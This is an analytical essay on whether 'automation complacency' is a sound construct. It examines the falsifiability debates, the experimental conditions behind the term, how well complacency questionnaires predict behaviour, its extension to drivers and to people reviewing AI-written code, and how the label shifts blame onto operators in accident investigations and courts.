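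Trust comes closest to complacency among the constructs that they did defend. If complacency means trusting the machine too much, as Kaber and Endsley proposed, then evidence that trust is measurable helps. But a trust questionnaire measures only how much an operator trusts the machine, not whether that is too much. To show that it is, a researcher has to compare the operator's trust with how often the machine is right, without using the failure that the operator missed as proof. A defender of complacency could meet these conditions, but showing that trust is a sound construct isn't enough to do so.

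### The rejoinder of 2010

Dekker and colleagues returned to the argument in 2010. In a sentence that de Winter quotes, they objected that human factors constructs reflect an empirical world less than they "create" one, "which would not even exist without those constructs". They did not focus on finding hypotheses that nobody could test.

Prinzel's team took students who paid more or less attention to things and, using the questionnaire and the median split, created a group "high in complacency" that other researchers could study. Something similar happens when a form for coding accidents includes a box for complacency. Investigators tick the box, an analyst counts the ticks, and the total looks like a discovery about pilots, although the form's designers had decided beforehand that the category would exist. Dekker and Nyce (2015), in *From figments to figures*, called the conversion of supposed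 mental states into numbers "ontological alchemy" and warned researchers not to underestimate how far their own work makes constructs "real".

Dekker connects this with the field's wish for scientific respectability. *Ergonomics and sustainability* (2013), which he co-wrote, describes mainstream ergonomics as "fundamentally empiricist and positivist", partly because of its origins in engineering. It compares the field with the behaviourist psychologists of the early twentieth century, who sought objectivity by leaving out consciousness. On this view, producing evidence systematically has helped the field stay confident in itself.

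In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel faulted human factors for failing a test that philosophers associate with physics, whereas the later papers fault it for trying so hard to resemble a natural science. A critic can consistently make both complaints by arguing that a field that claims the standing of a natural science should pass the tests of one. But the two complaints need different replies, because showing that a hypothesis about complacency is testable does not answer a critic who thinks the test already takes the category for granted.

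The argument about created worlds also proves less than its authors suggest. Every science uses categories and scales that people invented, including the temperature scale. The categories are a problem only if the results could not have surprised the people who chose them. In the 1993 experiments, people either responded to malfunctions on a display or did not. A researcher who had never heard the word "complacency" would have found the same difference between constant and changing reliability. Dekker's argument is much stronger against the group that the median split produced.

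### De Winter's proposal to judge by prediction

Joost de Winter, of Delft University of Technology, thought that both sides were repeating an older quarrel. Between 1932 and 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered whether anyone can measure sensations. Among the work it criticized was a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. Norman Campbell, a physicist on the committee, held that proper measurement requires something like addition. Two rods laid end to end have a combined length, but there is no comparable way to add one sensation to another. The committee concluded that psychological attributes are not quantities. Stevens responded by defining measurement more loosely, as assigning numbers to things according to a consistent rule.

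De Winter settles the dispute with an idea from the statistician David Hand, who places measurements on a continuum. Representational measurements, such as length, are at one end, where relations between the numbers match relations between the objects. Operational measurements are at the other end, where the procedure defines the thing measured. A score for quality of life is close to the operational end. It may not correspond to any quantity in the world, but it might still help doctors predict which patients are at risk of suicide.

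De Winter puts workload and situation awareness near the operational end. He agrees with the 2008 reply that they are not part of an empirical reality, and concludes that it is pointless to argue about whether they exist. Instead, they should be judged by how well they predict things. This requires researchers to specify their measuring procedures very carefully, because only the procedure gives the construct meaning.

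De Winter then checked whether they do, using workload as his case. He found about 30 questionnaires for measuring it. For the 22 that turned up at least five times in Google Scholar, he counted the documents that mentioned each one in successive four-year periods. The NASA Task Load Index had come to be mentioned far more than the rest. He saw no sign that this was because researchers had kept improving it. Users had been raising the same problems since the index appeared in 1986, including inconsistent labels at the ends of its scales, and nobody had corrected them. He thought it had become popular mainly because it was already popular. He agreed here with Dekker and Hollnagel, who had described workload as "a measure defined by consensus, rather than by reference to a model".

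De Winter's cases did not include complacency, but his standard is easy to apply to it, and the results are mixed. In Prinzel's experiment, scores on the complacency questionnaire predicted how well students monitored the automation. However, the questionnaire may partly pick out people whose minds wander at any task. If so, it can still be used to predict who will miss failures, but it is much harder to tell whether complacency causes the misses.

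Even a definition of complacency based on missed failures can pass de Winter's test if the researcher uses misses on one occasion to predict misses on another. An operator's misses on Monday cannot explain those same misses, but they might predict how many failures the operator will miss on Friday. That prediction could easily fail, since misses may depend more on the day's workload than on the operator.

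Under strict operationalism, the measurement procedure defines the concept, so a questionnaire score, a looking rate and a count of misses are different attributes that share a name. A reviewer who combines questionnaire studies with studies of misses under the heading "complacency" is assuming that the scores and the misses are correlated.

Ten years later, de Winter was less hopeful that the field would meet his own standard. De Winter and Eisma (2024) wrote in *Ergonomics & Human factors* that the field's terminology was "internally inconsistent and hardly predictive-valid". *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025) disputes this with evidence that measures of situation awareness predict performance. Dekker replied to de Winter in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that courts and investigators treat these constructs as real defects in people, whatever researchers intend.

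### What is left of the objection

The charge of immunity to falsification does not apply to all research on complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested hypotheses that could have failed, and their results ruled out some explanations that people still offer. The charge does apply to any explanation that takes the miss as its evidence of complacency. It also has some force against the broad thesis that complacency makes operators miss failures, because the word can be defined in different ways. Dekker remarks in the passage quoted by the Minot Skeptical Society that people who use folk models are not tied to particular definitions and can interpret the concepts as they please. Suppose a study found that operators who seldom looked missed no more failures than anyone else. A defender of the thesis could reply that complacency is really an attitude. If a questionnaire on attitudes also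 failed to predict misses, the defender could say that complacency shows itself in behaviour. The thesis would then survive both studies, even though each tested a falsifiable hypothesis.

Researchers can prevent this by choosing a definition before they collect the data and accepting the result. Doing so takes little effort, and it is as possible for complacency as for any other construct. The weakness is therefore in research practice, whereas "immune" implies that it is built into the concept.

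Complacency is harder to rule out when investigating a single accident. Suppose the NTSB's gaze data from San Antonio had shown the driver's eyes on the road throughout. That would have undermined the finding that the infotainment system had distracted the driver. The finding of overreliance might have survived, because an investigator could say that the driver had seen the stationary Honda ahead and waited for the car to brake. But if overreliance is compatible with both patterns of gaze, neither pattern is evidence for it. To make the finding testable, the investigator would have to write down, before examining the gaze data, which pattern would clear the driver of overreliance.

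Investigators also see a biased sample, because they are called in only when something has gone wrong. In the invented example, they would meet the 30 operators who missed the failure and find that 18 of them (60%) had looked rarely. They would not meet the 70 who caught it, of whom 20 (29%) had looked just as rarely. Without the second percentage, they cannot tell how incriminating the first is.

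Even a well-tested general claim would not establish the cause of each individual miss. Suppose that looking rarely explains the whole difference between the two groups in the example and never helped anyone catch the failure. About 7 of the 38 operators who looked rarely would still have missed the failure if they had looked as often as the others, because 19% of the frequent lookers missed it. An investigator who blamed rare looking for all 18 misses in that group would be wrong in about 7 cases, and the looking rates alone would not show which ones.

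## How far the word has spread beyond the conditions that were tested

If writers can redefine "complacency" whenever a study contradicts it, they can also apply the word to almost any lapse. Dekker and Hollnagel raise this as a separate objection in *Human factors and folk models*, writing that folk models "easily get overgeneralised to situations they were never meant to speak about". SKYbrary warns that people may soon see complacency "everywhere" because nobody has defined it properly. *Explaining the Patterns of Breakdown*, a chapter in the third edition of Dekker's *Field Guide*, calls complacency a "currently popular" explanation and tells investigators to avoid it altogether.

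The word turns up in many places. Thirty-two other articles on SKYbrary link to its entry on complacency, including articles on hot-air balloons, fuel exhaustion, aircraft de-icing and mood. CAA's *It won't happen to me*, an article from New Zealand's aviation regulator, uses an example with no automation, in which a driver who has never met another car at a certain country intersection one day pulls out without checking.

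These uses aren't mistakes in themselves, since "complacency" was an ordinary word long before psychologists borrowed it, and a safety article may use it in that sense. A writer overgeneralises by relying on an experimental finding in a setting where nobody has shown that the experiment's conditions hold or don't matter.

### The conditions in the 2010 review

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, reports that operators become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones draw their attention away from the automation. This condition matters because in the 1993 experiment, people who only had to monitor the automation caught its failures very efficiently. The review also reports that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

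The 1993 effect also depended on the automation's reliability staying constant, and Innes-Jones singled out automation that operators perceive as highly reliable. In her account, which Aerossurance quotes, operators weigh the lower workload from monitoring less against the risk that the automation will fail.

Experts show the effect too, but the finding about competing tasks limits the situations in which anyone should expect it. A writer who repeats only the finding about experts makes the effect look more general than the experiments did.

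### In a cockpit

The 1993 experimenters modelled their task on flying, and the conditions they tested fit a cockpit best. During an approach, a crew talks to controllers, runs checklists and configures the aircraft while monitoring the automation. The pilots are experts, and modern autopilots seldom fail.

In cruise, the same crew may have little to do except monitor. The experiments give much less reason to expect complacency then, so an investigator who blames it for a failure the crew missed during a quiet hour needs other evidence. Fatigue or boredom might be better explanations, because long flights last far longer than the 30-minute sessions in which people monitored so well.

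Failures were also far more common in the laboratory than in flight. The automated routine had to miss malfunctions often enough for the experimenters to calculate a detection rate, whereas an airline pilot may go years without seeing an autopilot fail. Going that long without a failure might make pilots check even less than the students did. It might also make them mistake the signs of a failure for something else, which is a different problem from not checking.

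Researchers could test whether the finding applies to airline crews by recording where they look during equally busy approaches in a simulator. Some crews would have recently seen the automation fail, and others would not. If the same effect occurs, crews who haven't seen a recent failure should check the automation less and miss more unannounced failures.

An investigator can also use the tested conditions to reject the label. The 1973 Boston crew were busy experts, but they were using an unfamiliar instrument that the captain distrusted, so the laboratory effect does not support calling them complacent.

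### In a partly automated car

A system such as BlueCruise leaves the driver with almost nothing to do by hand. A driver who only watches the road is therefore in much the same position as the participants in the 1993 experiment who only monitored, and that experiment gives no reason to expect the driver to miss more failures.

The NTSB found that the driver in the San Antonio crash had started using the infotainment system, a competing task that the driver chose. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the extra tasks, so their results describe how people divide their attention when they must do several jobs at once. Those results cannot explain why someone takes up a second task that nobody required, which is probably what most needs explaining in the car.

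The car's reliability is also harder to describe with a single figure. A system may keep to its lane on the same commute for months and still fail to brake for a stationary car. The driver's experience is evidence that the system is reliable, but mostly in ordinary traffic. Most drivers know how to drive but have had little or no training in supervising a machine that drives.

Researchers would need to record the same drivers' gaze on similar roads, with the automation on and off, from the first week of ownership. They would also have to log when each driver picked up a phone or touched the screen. If the laboratory effect carries over, drivers who are equally busy with something else should look at the road less as they drive more miles without incident, and more after the car makes a mistake. If drivers watch the road well until they pick up a phone, distraction explains the misses, and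 researchers should study why automation makes the phone more tempting.

### Reviewing the output of an AI system

Several recent papers on AI cite the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* for its finding that experts are affected too, but leave out the condition that other tasks compete for the operator's attention. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites it as evidence that complacency and automation bias affect "naive and expert users alike". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about generative models that write, defend and attack software, says that overseeing "a system that is usually right induces automation complacency and automation bias" and that this effect resists training and instruction. The review reports that automation bias resists training and instruction, but says only that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

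Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, extends the idea to doctors who oversee diagnostic AI and describes complacency as a behaviour, "humans allocating less scrutiny to automated channels". Vu and colleagues, by contrast, say the expectation that automation will work is a consequence of complacency, whereas in NASA's old definition a similar assumption came before the lapse in vigilance. These writers disagree about both the conditions and what the word refers to.

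Competing work is probably common among people who review AI output. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a 2026 analysis of what software developers say about reviewing code, quotes one who says that "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available". But it also reports that reviewers of AI-written code often have to work out what the code was meant to do before they can tell whether it is wrong, a difficulty that the 1993 participants did not have. Participants in that experiment could easily see a malfunction if they had time to look, whereas a code reviewer may read a faulty line several times and still not see the fault.

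In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of declining scrutiny in real work by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth, and those whose approvals rose tended to cut their comments. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

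The researchers consider three explanations: reviewers had reasonably come to trust the agents more, a growing backlog had pushed them towards approval, or habit had made them inspect the code less closely. They favour habit combined with a growing workload, mainly because approvals rose while comments fell. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read. Approvals of human-written code fell over the same months. This rules out a general drift towards leniency, but we would expect the same pattern if only the agents had improved.

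Yu and colleagues' best evidence that improved code doesn't explain the rise in approval is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. But experienced reviewers may have learned to give the agents clearer instructions or more suitable work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly, and that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved. Coding agents have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so reviewers today have better grounds for approving the agents' work.

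In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) write that reflexive approval "mirrors automation complacency", and they tested whether reviewers' comments also deteriorated. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific code and whether they asked for action. None of the four declined. This could happen if reviewers read as carefully as before and found fewer problems, or if they skipped most of the code and read a few parts properly.

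A controlled experiment can remove the uncertainty about quality, because the researchers know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks, one at a time, with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and in the other two it was wrong but passed them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

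In the 71 tasks that had a hidden defect and usable results, participants failed to fix 43 of the defects and never recognised 39 of those 43.

| What participants did beyond running the required checks | Unrecognised defects |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem other than the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |

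In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants who reran the example did check the agent's work, but their check could miss the mistake.

Dissanayake and colleagues say one of their findings "resembles established patterns of automation complacency". Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive. Neither of the main laboratory conditions was present. Participants worked on one task at a time, and the agent was initially wrong in four of the six tasks, so its record was unlikely to make them complacent.

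The experiments behind the word "complacency" concerned people too busy to monitor a display. The 23 generic checks could also be called complacency, on the grounds that they were "too little" checking, but the word would then refer to the quality of a check. Tasks in which participants caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for the rest, which seems to support the "too little" reading, although repairing a defect also takes time. But a reviewer who doesn't know which test to run needs different help from one who doesn't bother to test. In this study, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, so knowledge probably accounts for part of the problem.

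People also miss things in plain sight without any automation. Shin recounts an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla, although many had looked straight at it. In another study Shin cites, doctors who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. If the source makes no difference, the doctors were responding to advice in general, and "automation complacency" is the wrong name for what happened.

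To test whether the laboratory finding applies to AI review, researchers would have to plant errors at a known, constant rate in otherwise good output, vary how much other work the reviewers had, and record which parts of the output they examined. Some errors should be obvious to any attentive reader, and others should take expertise to find. If busy reviewers opened the relevant files less and less often and caught fewer and fewer of the obvious errors, that would be good evidence that the finding applies.

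### Whether "overreliance" avoids the problem

Many researchers who study AI now prefer "overreliance". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, by "accepting incorrect outputs or inappropriately delegating decisions". The paper adopts an earlier description of overreliance as "the actual action conducted", not a feeling or an attitude. This is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's proposal to study performance instead of states of mind.

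Measuring overreliance by people's behavior answers the objection about decomposition fairly well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance this way, most of which used decisions in more than one step. When people answer a question before they see the AI's advice and then answer again, a researcher can count how often they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. That count can be zero, so a claim that people overrely in a given setting is falsifiable.

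A weakness of the definition is that a person can accept a wrong output without relying on the system more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose an AI tool answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly, and a person working alone would get 80 right. If the person can't tell which of the tool's answers are wrong, accepting them all gives 95 right answers and 5 acts of "overreliance". Rejecting them all avoids overreliance but gives 15 fewer right answers. Counting accepted errors therefore isn't enough to show that a person relied on the tool too much. A researcher also has to show that the person could have recognised the errors with reasonable effort.

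"Overreliance" also spreads easily. Ibrahim and colleagues extend it to emotional support, relationship advice and companionship, while acknowledging that it is harder to detect where there are no clear benchmarks for a correct answer. Defining it as "accepting incorrect outputs" means little if nobody can say which outputs are incorrect. To count reports of overreliance in a database of 1,339 AI incidents, they used a different definition: relying on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This definition largely overlaps with complacency, and somebody still has to decide what was adequate.

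Complacency also appears as a proposed cause of overreliance. Raees and Papangelis write that people may over-rely because they believe the system is superior, a belief "initiated by" complacency or automation bias. Ibrahim and colleagues list "complacency bias" among the mechanisms that researchers have proposed, and say definitions agree that overreliance arises from misaligned trust or expectations. Once the definition includes a cause, a study that counts accepted errors cannot test whether misplaced trust was responsible. The behaviour can be measured clearly, but its explanation still depends on the undefined term "complacency".

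Some explanations don't need the word "complacency". Ibrahim and colleagues also mention saving time and limits on how much people can process. Some people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they had knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work. One said "I know I am doing it" and called it a problem of discipline. This fits Innes-Jones's idea of weighing costs against benefits, which researchers could test by raising the stakes and seeing whether people check more.

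### When wide use reflects a general effect

Defenders can reply that people use a word widely when the thing itself is widespread. Safety specialists can write about fatigue in pilots, lorry drivers and nurses without overgeneralising, because lack of sleep impairs all three. The 2010 review partly supports this reply. It found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention playing a central part in both. An effect that depends on attention could well occur wherever people supervise machines.

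Counting the fields that use the word can't settle the matter, but experiments that make the same change in several settings could.

| Change the experimenter makes | Expected if there is one general effect | Expected if different problems share a name |
|---|---|---|
| Gives operators a second task | They check less and miss more in the cockpit, the car and AI review | Misses increase in some settings and not in others |
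| Makes the automation's reliability vary | Busy operators catch more failures in all three settings | It helps in some settings and makes no difference in others |
| Teaches operators what kinds of error to look for | It helps much less than reducing their other work | It is the main remedy in some settings |
| Presents the same wrong output as a colleague's work | Operators check it more closely | They miss the error just as often |

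The results would not have to match exactly, because a pilot and a code reviewer do different work. But the same changes should shift detection in the same direction, and how often people check should account for much of the difference in detection. The last row tests whether the effect is specific to automation. If the label made no difference, researchers might still have found a general effect of relying on any trusted source.

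So far, the evidence from AI review doesn't fit a single effect very well. People missed hidden defects while doing one task at a time with an agent they had good reason to doubt, and most of them had checked its work. Complacency could still affect busy reviewers of more reliable agents. Researchers could test this by having the same reviewers work under both conditions and checking whether the additional misses in the second come from files they never opened.

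## How a missed failure becomes a fault of character

People who read an accident report that calls a pilot complacent will probably think less of the pilot, whatever the investigator meant by the word. *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* describes the pilots of a VIP jet who thought a warning light for the aircraft's pitch control system was a false alarm. During the descent the jet pitched up and down so violently that seven passengers who weren't wearing seat belts died. The pilots then faced charges.

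Dekker adds that the light had been on for four months and that no checklist covered it. The crew could have avoided the oscillations by slowing below 260 knots, but no manual contained that procedure. He argues that pilots cannot "ignore" a light for which there is no procedure. That goes too far, since a crew can ask a mechanic about a light that never goes out. But the four uneventful months, unlike a charge of negligence, help explain why these pilots took the light for a false alarm.

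An accusation of complacency often combines several claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim about an operator | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| She missed the failure | She could have detected it, and she did not do so in time |
| She was complacent | She was checking less often than the task required |
| She is a complacent person | She checks too little on many occasions and with different systems, when other people in her position do not |
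| She is at fault | Others could reasonably expect her to check more, given what she knew and what else she had to do |

An operator can be at fault for a single lapse that is out of character. An operator who habitually checks too little can still be blameless for missing a failure while she was dealing with an emergency. People move easily between these claims because "complacent" can mean that an operator checked too little, that she was at fault, or that she has a flaw of character.

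Dekker mainly objects that the word "complacency" implies too little motivation. He tells investigators that they have not finished if their explanation still depends on "people not motivated to try hard enough". He bases this on a principle he calls local rationality, which holds that people in dangerous jobs want to stay alive and do what makes sense to them given what they know and what they are trying to achieve. The 1993 experiments give him some support, because a lack of effort does not explain why people monitored well until the experimenters gave them other tasks.

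Dekker's phrase "judgments in disguise" is about hindsight. An investigator who writes that a crew failed to notice a change of mode is comparing them with an imaginary crew who noticed it, and can pick out that change only because it turned out to matter. But the captain in the Boston crash left out altitude callouts that the checklist already required, so an investigator can fault him without relying on hindsight. Dekker's objection is strongest when the investigator sets the standard after the accident.

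### Why observers blame the person

People often explain what others do by their character. In a 1967 experiment, the social psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave American students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writers had been told which side to take, they thought that those who had defended Castro liked him more than those who had opposed him. Lee Ross later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error. The students could read the essays but had to imagine the pressure on the writers. An investigator with a cockpit recording is in a similar position, because the recording captures the pilots' words but leaves out much of what the pilots were dealing with.

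The tendency is less general than textbooks once suggested. In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies of a related claim, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. He found almost no difference on average, but the pattern did appear for bad events, which would include accidents.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the work that came before it. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review anaesthesia cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the injury was permanent, the reviewers were about 30 percentage points less likely to rate the care as appropriate.

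Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, divide a verdict of human error into two claims: that somebody's performance just before the incident was clearly flawed, and that it led directly to the outcome. They point out that people rarely make this judgment unless something has gone wrong or nearly has, and they call it "a process of social judgment rather than a scientific conclusion". That description is too sweeping, because the second claim is causal and investigators can test it in a simulator. Knowledge of the outcome distorts the first claim, that the performance was flawed.

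One of their cases shows how much a verdict on character can leave out. An elderly patient needed emergency surgery for a blood clot in the arm, and had a heart attack at some point around the operation. The anaesthetist had apparently believed there was too much fluid in the patient's blood vessels, when there was too little. Signs of heart failure suggested too much, while very high blood sugar and an earlier dose of a diuretic suggested too little. The anaesthetist treated the patient's low oxygen and high blood pressure throughout the operation. Other anaesthetists who reviewed the case thought the circumstances should have prompted closer monitoring. A harsh reviewer could call the failure to monitor more closely complacency, but the anaesthetist was working hard with a mistaken understanding of the patient's condition, which more diligence alone might not have corrected.

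### Complacency as a vice

Philosophers have tried to define complacency as a moral failing, which is closer to what most readers take the word to mean. In *On Complacency* (2006), Jason Kawall argues that it has four parts. A person culpably overestimates how well they are doing at something, which makes them too satisfied with themselves. As a result, they feel too little need to improve or keep up their efforts, so they do too little.

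"Culpably" is essential to the definition. Kawall imagines a woman who gives generously to a respected charity, where an employee steals the money. She mistakenly believes she has helped people, but she is not complacent, because she had good reason to believe it. A complacent person has overlooked evidence they could and should have noticed. Similarly, an operator would not be complacent if they checked a system exactly as their training required and missed a kind of failure the training left out.

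Kawall also discusses the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford's example of a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. The owner has doubts about the ship, but he talks himself out of them by recalling how many voyages it has survived. Kawall calls this hypocritical complacency, because the owner deceives himself. If the doubts had never occurred to him, his complacency would have been of the pure kind.

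A long record of success is good evidence, and an operator who trusts an autopilot because of such a record is not culpable for that alone. The shipowner also relied on his ship's record, but he knew that the ship was old, poorly built and often in need of repair. To show that the operator was complacent in Kawall's sense, an accuser would have to identify the contrary evidence that the operator neglected, such as an earlier fault or a warning in training.

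This definition and the behavioural one classify people differently. Kawall says that someone who does the right thing only under pressure may still be complacent. A driver who watches the road only because the car sounds an alarm could therefore be complacent even while checking as often as they should. Someone can also skip checks without being complacent in Kawall's sense. One programmer whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to skipping checks and called it a problem of discipline. Kawall's complacent person believes that they have done enough, so he would classify this programmer as weak-willed. He would classify someone who skipped the checks because they didn't care about the work as apathetic.

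Kawall's sense of "complacent" includes fault, so an investigator has to establish fault before using the word that way. If "complacent" means only that the operator looked too rarely, it doesn't imply fault, because the operator may have had two urgent jobs to do. The inference from complacency to fault seems valid when a writer measures complacency in the behavioural sense but the reader understands it in the moral sense, which makes "judgments in disguise" an accurate description of such uses of the word.

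Kawall's definition also doesn't support calling somebody a complacent person in general. He defines complacency with respect to a particular project, and one of his examples is a basketball player who is complacent about making 45% of his free throws. The player could be very conscientious about everything else.

### Looking for complacent people with a questionnaire

To call someone a complacent person is to predict how they will behave on other days and with other machines. Psychologists have tried to measure people's tendency to be complacent, which they call complacency potential, and their results show how accurate such predictions are.

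Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, tested the original questionnaire on 24 non-pilots, who did the same simulated flying tasks as in the other experiments of that year. Among those who scored high for complacency potential, the correlation between score and the share of failures detected was −0.42. Differences in score were thus associated with about 18% of the variation in detection within that group. The researchers called the relationship modest.

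The correlation is also very uncertain. If half of the 24 participants counted as high scorers, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.80 to +0.20. Even with all 24, it could be almost zero.

The questionnaire's timing is another limitation. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such scales, notes that the 1993 scale measures attitudes before people have used the system, so it leaves out any trust they gain by using it. But in most accounts, complacency develops through experience with a reliable machine.

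In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) thought the old scale's items covered the wrong things. Those items concern how reliable and useful particular machines are, such as aircraft landing systems and medical scanners. The researchers wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation when busy, and gave them to 475 people online, along with the 12 old items they could find. The new items formed two separate scales, one about handing work over to automation ("Automation should be used to ease people's workload") and one about monitoring it ("Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time").

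The participants also imagined being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and rated how often they would monitor the automation. The last column of the table converts each correlation into a prediction about people who score above the median, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50 in 100.

| Scale | Correlation with how often people said they would monitor | People who would monitor less than the median, per 100 high scorers |
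|---|---|---|
| The 1993 complacency scale | −0.08 | 53 |
| New scale on handing over work | −0.07 | 52 |
| General tendency to trust machines | −0.15 | 55 |
| New scale on monitoring | −0.38 | 62 |

The old scale was therefore little better than a coin toss at predicting what people said they would do. The new monitoring scale did better, but would still misclassify 38 of every 100 high scorers. Its prediction was also easier to make, because agreeing that monitoring is a waste of time is much like saying you would rarely monitor. The correlation may show mainly that people answer similar questions consistently. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against real behaviour, for instance with eye tracking.

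Their data also cast doubt on the structure of the old questionnaire, because the new answers did not fit well into the four groups of items that Singh's team had identified. In three of the groups, answers to the items were so weakly correlated that reliability was below 0.40, whereas psychologists usually want at least 0.70.

In a NASA experiment reported in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) divided 30 people, most of them learning to fly, by their confidence in their ability to watch for rare signals. The two groups had done equally well in an earlier half-hour test of that ability. When they supervised automation while doing other tasks, the confident group scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the unconfident group scored 0.74.

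Complacent people, by Kawall's definition, overrate their own performance, but the poor monitors in this experiment underrated theirs. Unconfident people did worse than everyone else only when their automation's reliability was constant, so a personality test alone would not have predicted who missed failures. The groups were small, and Prinzel made them with a median split, so the exact figures may not replicate.

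Prinzel nevertheless concluded that low confidence affects whether an operator "will succumb to" complacency. DeVries's master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (2001), uses the same verb when it attributes complacency partly to personality. People succumb to temptations and illnesses, but the experiments provide no evidence that missing a faulty gauge is much like either.

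These studies leave room for some stable differences between people, but none is strong enough to justify calling a particular operator a complacent person. Even a much better questionnaire might not strengthen the case against the operator. If a ten-minute test could reliably identify people who check too little, an employer who gave one of them a monitoring job without using the test would bear much of the responsibility.

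### Courts, inquests and the nearest human

De Winter had defended psychological constructs as useful conventions for measurement. Dekker replied in 2015 that this defense does not free researchers from responsibility. He argued that by counting cases in which people "lost situation awareness" and treating the loss as a cause of accidents, researchers helped make it possible for investigators and courts to accuse practitioners of losing it. He includes complacency among the terms people use this way.

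The argument is partly persuasive. A researcher who defines complacency as infrequent looking can foresee that a jury will hear an accusation of smugness, and could easily avoid this by writing "infrequent looking". It is much less clear that changing the word would protect anyone. The *Field Guide* itself describes the captain of a Boeing 747 that narrowly missed a building in fog. His co-pilot was not qualified for that kind of approach and was flying under a waiver, and both the co-pilot and the flight engineer were ill. A court tried the captain for endangering his passengers, and the airline demoted him. He later killed himself. The prosecution did not need a psychological concept, because it could ask why he had not diverted to another airport.

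An older term such as "negligence" can also do more damage than "complacency". After a military helicopter crashed in Scotland in 1994, killing all 29 people aboard, senior officers found the dead pilots guilty of gross negligence. In 2011 the British government set that finding aside because the rules allowed it only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever", and there had been doubt. The unjust finding had stood for well over a decade, but the pilots' families could eventually point to a standard that the officers had not met. Complacency has no comparable standard, so a family would find it harder to get a finding of complacency overturned.

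Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the pattern that worries Dekker a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The word "complacency" would work well for shifting blame this way because it directs attention to the person who was supposed to be watching, though her concept doesn't depend on any particular label.

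Experiments partly support her. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Most of the accidents in dispute involve mistakes by both, because the automation failed and the operator missed the failure.

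These experiments varied who made the mistake, not the words describing it. Other research suggests that wording affects blame. In 2010 Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky described a restaurant fire to two groups of people. One group read that a diner "had ignited the napkin", and the other that the napkin "had ignited". Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more of the damages. To test "complacency" in the same way, researchers could show two groups the same record of a driver's gaze, calling it "complacency" for one group and using a neutral description such as "looked at the road every twelve seconds" for the other. If the group that read "complacency" blamed the driver more, Dekker's charge would have direct support.

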